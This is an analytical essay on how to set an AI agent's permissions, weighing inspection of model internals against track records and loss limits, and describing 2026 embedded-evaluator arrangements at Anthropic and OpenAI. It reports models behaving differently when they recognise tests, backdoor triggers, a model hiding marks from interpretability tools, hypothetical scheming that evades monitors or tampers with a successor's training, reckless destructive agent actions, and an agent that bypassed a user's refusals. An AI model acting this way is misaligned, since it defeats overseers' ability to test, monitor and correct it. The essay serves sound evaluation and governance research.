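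Some evaluators have already stopped trusting certain test results. Anthropic said it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios that included blackmail and attempted murder because the model had often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

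But the error can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared agents in safety evaluations with agents making similar decisions in production. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A permission based on those evaluations would have been too strict. The study found the gap by comparing behaviour, which a developer can do without interpreting the model's internals, but only after letting the agent act in the real world.

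A model may behave better or worse in tests than in real use, and a clean test record can't show by itself whether the model's behavior in tests will carry over to real use. Wide permissions therefore need evidence besides more tests of the same kind, but it doesn't yet follow that this evidence is inside the model.

### What deeper access adds

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued for giving outside auditors deeper access to AI models. As far as the public knew, outside audits of leading models had until then relied on black-box access with limited documentation. Casper and colleagues based their case largely on how much better investigators can search with white-box access. Without it, investigators have to estimate gradients from many queries or borrow an attack from another model. Researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model, then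 tried them on the closed ones.

White-box investigators can also disturb the model's activations directly, without finding a text that would have the same effect. This can help with backdoors, because investigators may provoke the bad behaviour without knowing the trigger. Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide what to test. If training records showed that the developer had used hardly any forged invoices, auditors would know to concentrate their tests there, and a trigger that was rare in the first set of tests might be common in the next.

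These methods are useful now and require little understanding of how the model works, but they only search for failures. A gradient-based attack that finds nothing still leaves doubt about whether a failure exists, though less than a test that finds nothing. Casper and colleagues argue that a thorough understanding of the model's computation could do more, by giving auditors evidence *against* the existence of a failure, but they call scaling up that kind of analysis an open challenge. They describe white-box and outside-the-box access as "necessary but not sufficient" for rigorous audits.

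Tlaie and Farrell (2025) extend the argument to outside evaluations of general-purpose models and discuss how to protect developers' secrets. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that independent evaluators currently have too little time and access for rigorous tests, and recommends giving them standard, meaningful access. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) share the worry about models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically, but recommend using game theory to design better evaluations. If that works well enough, it weakens the argument that evaluators should inspect internals because tests are unreliable.

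Apollo Research, writing with AVERI, argues that evaluators need white-box access mainly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It asks for access to raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safety measures. It also asks for a version that lets evaluators turn down the model's internal representation of being tested, a technique known as steering. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour increased. Ordinary prompts can't replace steering, because a tester who writes "this is real" may only make the model more suspicious.

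These requests don't all support an equally strict cap. On the three-level access scale, the chain of thought and the less restricted versions belong to level 1, and fine-tuning belongs to level 2. Only activations, and probably steering, need level 3. The experiment on Fable 5.2 needed only a prompt. Apollo's claim that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result is rather strong, since Hsu and Arnesen found that announcing an evaluation changed little. Apollo is itself an evaluator that would use the access, but that doesn't make its experiments less informative.

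### What the tools would have to do

The invoice company needs to know q, the share of tests the model recognised. It would also like to know whether a mistaken payment was an accident. A log would record only the action, but inspecting the model's internals can apparently help answer this. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these were transgressive.

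Anthropic's own measurements suggest that a model's internals hold information that its text does not. Apollo cites an analysis of Mythos Preview that found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers with interpretability tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. A buyer therefore knows that the test results need correcting, but not by how much.

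These rates are also only as reliable as the tools used to produce them. Donnelly and colleagues built a model that hid a mark in its answers when it recognised a test, and found that none of the three families of interpretability methods they tried could reliably recover the mark. So this part of the argument can't depend on interpretability working now.

Srivastava's analysis illustrates how much the quality of the inspection tools matters. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, here to detect whether the dangerous trigger is active. Its quality, γ, is 1 if it is perfect and close to 0 if it does little better than guessing. The number of samples sufficient to estimate risk grows with 1/γ². To get within one percentage point with 95% confidence, about a million samples are enough with a perfect probe, and about a hundred million with γ = 0.1. The comparison with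 black-box testing also somewhat favors inspection, because Srivastava lets only the white-box evaluator use samples from deployment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known optimist about better inspection tools. His April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may teach you something, but you wouldn't rely on it. Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal a wide range of problems, including deception and jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei would "bet strongly" on it becoming a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic within 5 to 10 years. When the essay appeared, Anthropic had found over 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model,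 and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

The essay also gives what may be the best reason to inspect a model's internals. Training rewards a model for appearing well behaved, so its good behaviour afterwards is partly a result of that pressure. Amodei suggests treating interpretability like a hidden exam that the model never trains on. If developers keep it out of training, its findings can differ from the test results and reveal something that more testing would not.

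A supporter of the cap can accept that the tools are immature and argue that an agent shouldn't be allowed to make payments freely until someone can establish that this is safe, and that the ceiling should rise as the tools improve. But permission ≤ f(access) sets the ceiling by access alone, so an agent qualifies for the top level even if its auditor has full access but unreliable tools. For the ceiling to rise with the tools, it would have to depend on what inspectors can establish, which moves the cap towards the rival rule based on evidence.

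### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes an older argument for replacing black-box models with ones that people can inspect. This may seem to support a cap, but it is a case for using a different model rather than for limiting a black box's permissions. The paper discusses systems such as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from one Florida county, three rules based mainly on age and past offences predicted new arrests about as well. If clerks enter 1% of the factors wrongly, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error, whereas anyone can check the three rules by eye.

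Rudin wants people to use models they can read from the start, instead of black boxes that have to be explained afterwards. An explanation that matches a black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. Rudin considers a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

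A short list of rules can't extract the details from a supplier's rambling email, so the stricter rule would probably leave the language model in place for that job. But once the model has extracted the supplier, amount and account number, the decision to pay uses structured data, on which Rudin found that simple models do well. The company could make that decision with readable rules, such as paying if the supplier is known, the account is unchanged and the amount matches an order. That may be the most practical lesson of Rudin's argument for the invoice case, but a cap based only on the language model's internals would be no higher if the company adopted such rules.

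### Rewarding developers for openness

A cap might also encourage developers to produce the tools and models required for it to work. Casper and colleagues argue that developers now have strong incentives to limit auditors' access unless the law requires it, because information might leak and audits might expose weak performance or poor risk management and lead to legal liability. Rudin adds that a company can profit from an opaque model without bearing the consequences of the model's individual mistakes. Under a cap, a developer that refused access would lose customers who wanted agents that could pay suppliers, and developers that allowed access could sell to them.

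This is plausible, and Amodei saw a similar commercial opportunity even without a cap. Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations, and Amodei invited competitors to respond by investing in it too. But he also mentioned mortgage assessments, where the law already requires explainable decisions and opacity kept companies from using these models at all. The requirement seems to have worked as a ban there, at least up to 2025. It is unclear whether it also led anyone to build a more explainable language model.

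The reward also depends on what the cap measures. Suppose one developer spends two years making a model easier to interpret, and another gives auditors full access to an ordinary one. Under f(access), both reach level 3 and get the same permissions, so the cap rewards openness but not the two years of work. A cap based on what auditors could understand would reward the first developer, but it might tempt the second to train its model to look good to the auditors' tools. Amodei warns against training on interpretability results because doing so would destroy their value as an independent check.

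Amodei did not think governments should require such inspections yet, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He recommended that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, in the hope of a "race to the top". An access-based cap partly answers his objection, because a regulator could write "full activations and gradients for more than 20 business days" into a rule today, though nobody can yet write an equally clear rule for how well an auditor must understand what the activations mean.

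## The case for setting permissions by conduct and possible harm

People who reject an inspection cap would set an agent's permissions by how well it has done the job so far, how much damage it could do, whether that damage is reversible, and what outside limits apply to it. They may also use evidence from inspecting the model's internals, but they don't require it before granting a permission.

Singapore's official framework for AI agents takes a similar approach. Its regulator, IMDA, says the risk from an agent's actions depends on factors such as their scope and reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy. IMDA suggests that organisations limit an agent's tools and its access to outside systems at the planning stage. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), adds baseline testing and significant checkpoints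 that require human approval. An invoice company could do all of this without access to the model's weights.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for accepting results without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium's mechanism was still uncertain after half a century of use as a mood stabiliser. London thinks it is often reasonable to use treatments we can't explain, because medical theories are less reliable than good trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Another trial tested beta-carotene and retinol in people at high risk of lung cancer. Researchers stopped it early because those who took the supplements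 developed cancer and died more often than those who didn't.

So a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because its doctors can interpret it may harm patients for the sake of an explanation that could be wrong. But London wants regulators to restrict even an accurate black box to the tasks on which people have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants hospitals to compare it with standard care and keep checking it afterwards. In the invoice case, a good record of reading invoices would not justify letting the agent pay them.

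London's hardest example is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, apparently because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network was right about deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. This seems correct, but the dangerous pattern would have improved the network's score in a test on old hospital records. Someone had to notice that the test differed from the intended use, which is easier when people can read the model.

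The comparison with drugs has other problems. Language models recognise some tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response, which pills don't do. A developer may also replace a model every few weeks, while the pills on sale contain the compound tested in the trial. Fraudsters also adapt to agents, so the nearest medical parallel may be antibiotics, where bacteria evolve resistance and an old trial result stops being a good guide.

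Software is easier to test than a drug in some ways, though. The company could have the agent draft payments alongside the clerk for three months, compare their decisions on real invoices, and withdraw it within minutes if it did badly. A record from real work also avoids some of the problems with artificial tests, although a model could still detect that a clerk was checking it.

London was mainly discussing systems that make a diagnosis or prediction, not systems that act on one. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. London's argument is therefore stronger for an agent that drafts payments than for one that sends them.

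### Interpretability as one layer of defence

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, replied within weeks to Amodei's hope for a reliable "MRI for AI". In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejected his earlier view that interpretability is the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He doesn't expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking a superintelligent system, whether by studying its behaviour or its internals.

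Researchers don't know what a complete explanation of a model would look like, so they can't easily tell how much they have missed. A model may represent one concept across many neurons, and the tools for separating these concepts make errors. Models also seem to contain many minor, half-learned behaviors and special cases. Even if researchers could explain 99% of a model, any deception might be in the other 1%. Finding evidence of deception is therefore easier than showing that there is none. A capable model might even learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

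Nanda thinks people demand more of behavioural tests than of interpretability. They rightly object that a model can fake good behaviour, but overlook equally serious problems with reading its internals. Nanda would use both, along with tricks such as questioning many copies of a model separately and looking for inconsistent answers. A probe that needs little compute could monitor every action and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it detected something suspicious.

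Combining checks helps most when they fail in different cases. If one check misses 10% of deceptive models and another misses 20%, the two together miss 2% when their failures are unrelated. If they mostly miss the same models, they could together miss as many as 10%. Imperfect inspection of a model's internals can therefore be useful even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, because it may catch models that the test misses.

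Nanda's own work has since moved in this direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he described his team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using methods it can test on current ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a "big convert" to probes, which he finds boring but effective.

This argument isn't about permissions, but it counts against a cap that lets an agent make payments freely once auditors have full access. It also weakens the case for relying on a clean record, since Nanda doubts behavioural evidence too. Nanda is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, and thinks systems short of superintelligence should be much easier to check and control.

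### What a limit is worth

Suppose one agent gets 1% of its payments wrong and can pay at most $100 at a time. Another gets only 0.01% wrong but can pay up to $1 million. If p is the error rate and L is the limit, the expected loss per payment is at most

p × L

| | Error rate | Limit per payment | Greatest expected loss per payment | Loss if 200 payments in a day all go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
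| Agent A | 1% | $100 | $1 | Up to $20,000 |
| Agent B | 0.01% | $1 million | $100 | Up to $200 million |

Agent B is 100 times as accurate as agent A, but its greatest expected loss is 100 times as large. If an inspection helped the developer cut B's error rate tenfold, that loss would fall from $100 to $10. Lowering B's limit to $10,000 instead would reduce the loss to $1 without any change to the model.

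The limit is also more certain than an error rate, which is an estimate that a hidden fault could make badly wrong. The last column holds even if the agent gets everything wrong. Amodei wrote that people don't use AI in many high-stakes financial settings partly because "we can't fully set the limits on their behavior". Although a bank can't fully set those limits either, it can refuse a payment the agent tries to make.

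Limits make an agent less useful, however. A company whose average invoice is €8,000 can't do much with an agent that pays at most $100, so it will want to know when a good record justifies a higher limit. One way to decide, offered here only as an illustration, is to choose an acceptable expected loss per payment, B, and use the 3/n bound on the error rate after n clean payments. The limit is then

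L ≤ B × n / 3

If the company accepts an expected loss of $1 per payment and the agent makes 200 payments a day, the limit grows like this:

| Clean payments so far | Highest limit | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $100 | 2 working days |
| 30,000 | $10,000 | About 7 months |
| 3 million | $1 million | 60 years |

The company could therefore justify a small limit almost immediately, but it would never justify the largest one from its own records. If 10,000 companies used the same agent at the same rate and pooled their records, they would reach three million payments in two days. Without pooled records, the company would need other evidence about large payments, or a clerk to approve them.

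### When limits and records are not enough

An expected loss of $100 per payment doesn't show how large a single loss could be. If agent B makes 10,000 payments, which takes 50 working days, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. A company with $500,000 in the bank might not survive that error. Other harms have no obvious limit in money. For example, if the agent emails the suppliers' bank details to a stranger, nobody can get them back.

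A record is a poor basis for permissions of this kind, because the company would have to learn from a mistake that does unacceptable harm. The company has to decide based on the possible harm, which usually means refusing the permission or requiring a person's approval. Sometimes the company can make the action reversible instead. If the bank holds every payment for 24 hours, the clerk can cancel it during that time.

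Limits on individual agents also don't prevent many copies from failing together. Suppose 10,000 companies use agent A and each makes one $100 payment. With an error rate of 1%, their expected total loss is $10,000. If the errors are independent, the total will almost always be between $7,000 and $13,000. If a shared flaw makes every copy fail at the same time, 1% of the time, the companies will usually lose nothing but occasionally lose $1 million in total. One phrase that fools the model could cause such a loss. Each company's limit would have worked as intended, and only someone who could see all the payments, perhaps the developer or a large bank, could have limited the total.

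This also makes pooled records less convincing. Three million clean payments show little about how agents would respond to a phrase that no fraudster has tried yet. Failures can also spread between agents, as when one approves a forged invoice and another relies on the approval. Conventus Law lists such cascading failures among the risks that Singapore's framework addresses.

A more basic weakness of the formula for raising limits is that it assumes the error rate stays the same as the limit rises. A fraudster has little reason to spend a week forging an invoice for $100, but might do so for $1 million. A model with a hidden aim could likewise behave well until it had enough access to achieve it. The company needs to know the error rate at the new limit, but its record only covers the old one.

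Raising the limit in small steps would keep the first theft only slightly larger than the previous limit allowed, but a model could still wait until the last step to steal. People may also pay less attention as the limit rises. Fintech News Singapore reports IMDA's warning that users may trust a system too much because it has been reliable. The case for looking inside a model is strongest when the model might be waiting to steal, provided that inspectors can find that aim.

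### How software practitioners decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* shows how some people set permissions in practice. Its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, half of them in Sweden and 13 of them at large companies. The participants used coding agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands on a person's computer. The researchers then turned what they had heard into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions gave these responses:

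| Response | Request or circumstance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | A controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Clearly bounded access | 81.3% |
| | Trust in the tool or vendor from experience or reputation | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards that constrain risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | A request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
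| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| | Deleting files | 23.4% |

These practitioners seem to think mostly about possible harm and outside limits, and noticeably less about the agent's record. The study does not list access to the model's weights as a factor. Nearly half of the interviewees used their agents despite saying they had only a partial understanding of how the agents behaved, or none. Survey respondents were more confident, with 73.0% claiming full understanding, although 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what the agents claimed to be doing.

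People don't always apply their own rules carefully. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests closely, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some code said they read none of it and shipped it because it passed a test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same approval fatigue among its users, who approve 93% of requests, according to Resilient Cyber. New users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, rising past 40% by their 750th session. Carelessness may not fully explain this increase, since Digital Watch reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often.

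A rule that depends on a record is less reliable when people approve actions without checking them. If a clerk approves 200 payments without reading them, the company has 200 approvals but hardly any evidence that the payments were right. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns software makers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want.

Writing the rules in advance may not solve the problem. The study cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some wrote policies based on the consequences of actions, some approved each action, and others relied on a model to review them. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. People who could set standing rules mostly chose to have the agent ask them, and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Someone other than a busy user probably needs to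 set the limits for them to work well.

Even a sensible limit may allow more than the user meant. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests. The agent stopped asking but carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals.

The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, whom the researchers found through their own contacts and social media. It describes how some software practitioners decide, and an accounts department may well decide differently. It also can't show that the practitioners' way of deciding is safe.

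### Inspection by the people affected

The losses so far have mostly fallen on the company that uses the agent, but other people may suffer instead. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a researcher's meetings. It has a good reason for each request it declines, such as a clash with an earlier appointment, so nobody would have stopped any single refusal. Over a week, though, it turns away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice.

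The invoice agent could do something similar. Suppose it queries unusual invoices and small suppliers send more of them, so small suppliers are regularly paid late. The agent has stayed within its payment limit and the company has lost nothing, so an expected-loss calculation for the company would not include this harm.

Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand over to a human. They call a system inspectable if people can compare its actions, including patterns across many of them, with those commitments. A million machine-readable justifications would not make a system inspectable if no human could read them.

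Affected people should also be able to contest what they find. For this they need recognised standing, meaning a right to demand an answer, and the time and resources to use it. Access to a model's weights provides none of these. A supplier with standing could ask why its invoices kept going unpaid, and the company would owe it an answer even if nobody could reconstruct how the agent made its decision. This would hold even if the company had done nothing wrong, though it might then have a good excuse.

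However, the account still raises the question of what happens inside the model. It requires systems to record enough of their reasoning for people to connect each action with the rules. Baum and colleagues also rely on the claim that, if a system is suitably robust, the reasons its outputs respond to can explain those outputs faithfully. If the agent's recorded reasons don't match what led it to delay the payment, the supplier may contest the wrong reasons.

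Baum and colleagues' standard can be stricter than an inspection cap. They would postpone the use of high-risk agents that can't meet it, and they suspect that current agents often can't. If paying suppliers counted as high-risk, the company might have to delay using its agent even after auditors had studied every weight in the model, because its suppliers would still have no usable record of how the agent treated them.

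## The case for inspecting the company as well as the model

The developer had probably been using the model on its own systems before the invoice company could rent it. Copies of the model may have written the developer's code, run experiments and helped to train the next version, all of which require much wider permissions than paying a supplier. An auditor who gets the finished weights months later learns little about this earlier use.

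Some people want assessors to inspect the company as well as the model, because they think much of the risk lies in how a developer trains its models, what it lets them do internally, and what its staff decide when something goes wrong. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper whose eight authors include Stephen Casper, recommends that developers start hosting embedded evaluators now. The evaluators would examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. Evaluators would examine permissions directly, but this wouldn't make the permissions depend on the examination, as an inspection cap would.

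### Why the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from internal use. A misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. If the successor reached customers, the invoice company's auditors could spend months searching its weights for a backdoor, even though the developer's records of who changed the training data might be much easier to check.

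Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, a company's monitors may not cover every place where its agents run, and its staff may ignore a warning. Even full access to the model's activations would not reveal either problem.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a more detailed argument about training. Testers who examine the final model before release can miss its scheming only if the model is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does anything flagrant while people are watching, and people understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Apollo wants to inspect earlier versions because they may be clumsier or easier to understand. It is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but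 considers it likely. Inspecting the training run won't help if a model's scheming is undetectable throughout training.

The records of what a developer did during training may matter even more than the earlier versions. Suppose staff notice that a model's reasoning mentions deceiving its testers, and they add training examples until the remarks stop. If this removes the aim of deceiving testers only half the time, and otherwise removes just the remarks, the finished model passes its tests either way. An inspector would need the records to know that there is still about a 50% chance of a hidden aim.

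This is a simplified version of Apollo Research's worry about the whole training process. Developers fix many problems during a training run, and each fix may be reasonable. But if they keep adding examples of nicer-looking reasoning whenever they see something alarming, the result becomes hard to distinguish from training the model directly to hide what alarmed them. Apollo wants developers to record what they observed each time and what they changed in response, then share the record with outsiders. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is acceptable, so even a reviewer with a perfect record might not know what to conclude from it.

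Assessors also need the training data to answer some questions. A test on an intermediate version can show that the model pretends to share its trainers' aims in that test, but not whether it did the same on its actual training tasks, where training would have rewarded it for pretending. The cause also affects how hard the problem is to fix. A faulty set of examples is fairly easy to replace, whereas pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks is much harder to remove. Apollo Research expects teams with deadlines to prefer the explanation that blames faulty examples, and wants someone independent to check.

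### Protecting the developer's secrets

All this requires access to some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that fit in a few sentences. Most training data is valuable only in bulk, so assessors can study it on the developer's machines while the developer limits how much leaves them. A clever change to the training algorithm is harder to protect, because an assessor who learns it will remember it. Developers would have to rely on confidentiality agreements, as companies already do when financial auditors see their unpublished accounts.

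Apollo suggests building trust gradually. A developer might start by sharing data from an old training run, whose secrets matter less, or only the data used between two versions of a model that behave very differently. It could also run the assessor's automated checks itself and send back the scores. That protects the data best, but the assessor would almost certainly need to see some raw examples to improve the checks.

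Training-run assessments need not delay a model's release, because assessors can work while training continues. The tests in the three-level access scale, by contrast, may need 20 business days with a nearly finished model. Apollo Research is less optimistic that developers will welcome outside help. Developers already look for faults that make a model less useful, and they know their own systems better than outsiders do. Outsiders are most useful for finding faults that don't hurt the product, because developers have the least commercial reason to look for those.

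### Four claims about subversion

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. An assessor should try to establish whether the company can make them. All four concern subversion, by which Apollo means a model's attempts to undermine the methods people use to align and control it or its successors. Only the first column of the table below comes from Apollo.

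| Claim | Evidence it needs | Could the finished model provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and tasks, reward signals, records of what staff changed | Hardly |
| Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion suggest no tendency towards it | The model, preferably with earlier versions | Mostly |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of internal use, and knowledge of what the monitors cover | No |
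| People would detect subversive reasoning | The model's raw reasoning, and the monitors that check it | Partly |

Full white-box access to a released model would therefore help an assessor mainly with the second claim and part of the fourth. For the rest, the assessor would need the company's records.

The claims also depend on one another. Suppose assessors find no attempts at subversion in six months of logs. If the monitors catch a share d of attempts, and catch or miss each one independently, the assessors can be 95% confident that the expected number of attempts was at most

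3/d

The limit is about 3 if the monitors catch 90% of attempts and 30 if they catch 10%. If they catch nothing, the clean logs set no limit. So the third claim is worth little until someone has established the fourth. The calculation also overstates how well the monitors work, since a capable model would try to act where there is no monitoring.

No set of logs could fully prove a claim of "never attempted", though one confirmed attempt would refute it. A developer could more realistically claim that attempts were rarer than some stated rate, if outsiders had tested its monitors.

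### From a promise to the first agreement

Embedded evaluators went from a proposal to a practice within about two months in autumn 2026. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to pace their development, and Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by pledging that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies also signed a White House accord promising to work with external auditors or evaluators, a looser commitment that doesn't specify employee-level access.

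At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little unless evaluators got the access and resources they needed and their findings influenced decisions about AI development.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". It said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would instead let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

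Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its results, although Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

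A company with a veto can suppress an unfavourable report, and the public may never learn that it existed. If the company can only redact the report, readers can at least see that something is missing and ask about it. But the company can still make a conclusion look unsupported by redacting the evidence for it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a different task.

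Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate four claims. That is 24 person-months of work, or six for each claim. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and training checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the researchers who could explain them.

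Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a narrower job. Its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

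METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's terms, under which METR sets its own priorities within that run and may sample the model's recorded attempts, the monitoring records and checkpoints. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

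Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. The analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but a customer who wants independent assurance gets less from it than from the other three.

The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest public terms. Apollo's column gives the terms as announced in November.

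| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, intervention records, monitoring systems, staff | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
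| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require some redactions | Apollo publishes two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Transluce publishes, and OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

All three count as embedded evaluations, or steps towards them, but the access differs greatly. If a cap raised an agent's permissions once its developer hosted "embedded evaluators", six weeks with a handful of models would count the same as near-employee access to a whole company. Both six weeks and four months are far shorter than the several years an AAL-3 audit would take.

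Some of the publication terms also weaken the main reason for putting an assessor inside the company. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Apollo and GovAI locate much of the risk in internal use, so the public would learn least about the models where an inside assessor is needed more than anywhere else. The unredacted findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them.

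Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the same thing independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, but it is unrelated to hardware attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a week. If the records don't show it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. However, under a term Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

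### The dispute over Apollo's access

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while discussions continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

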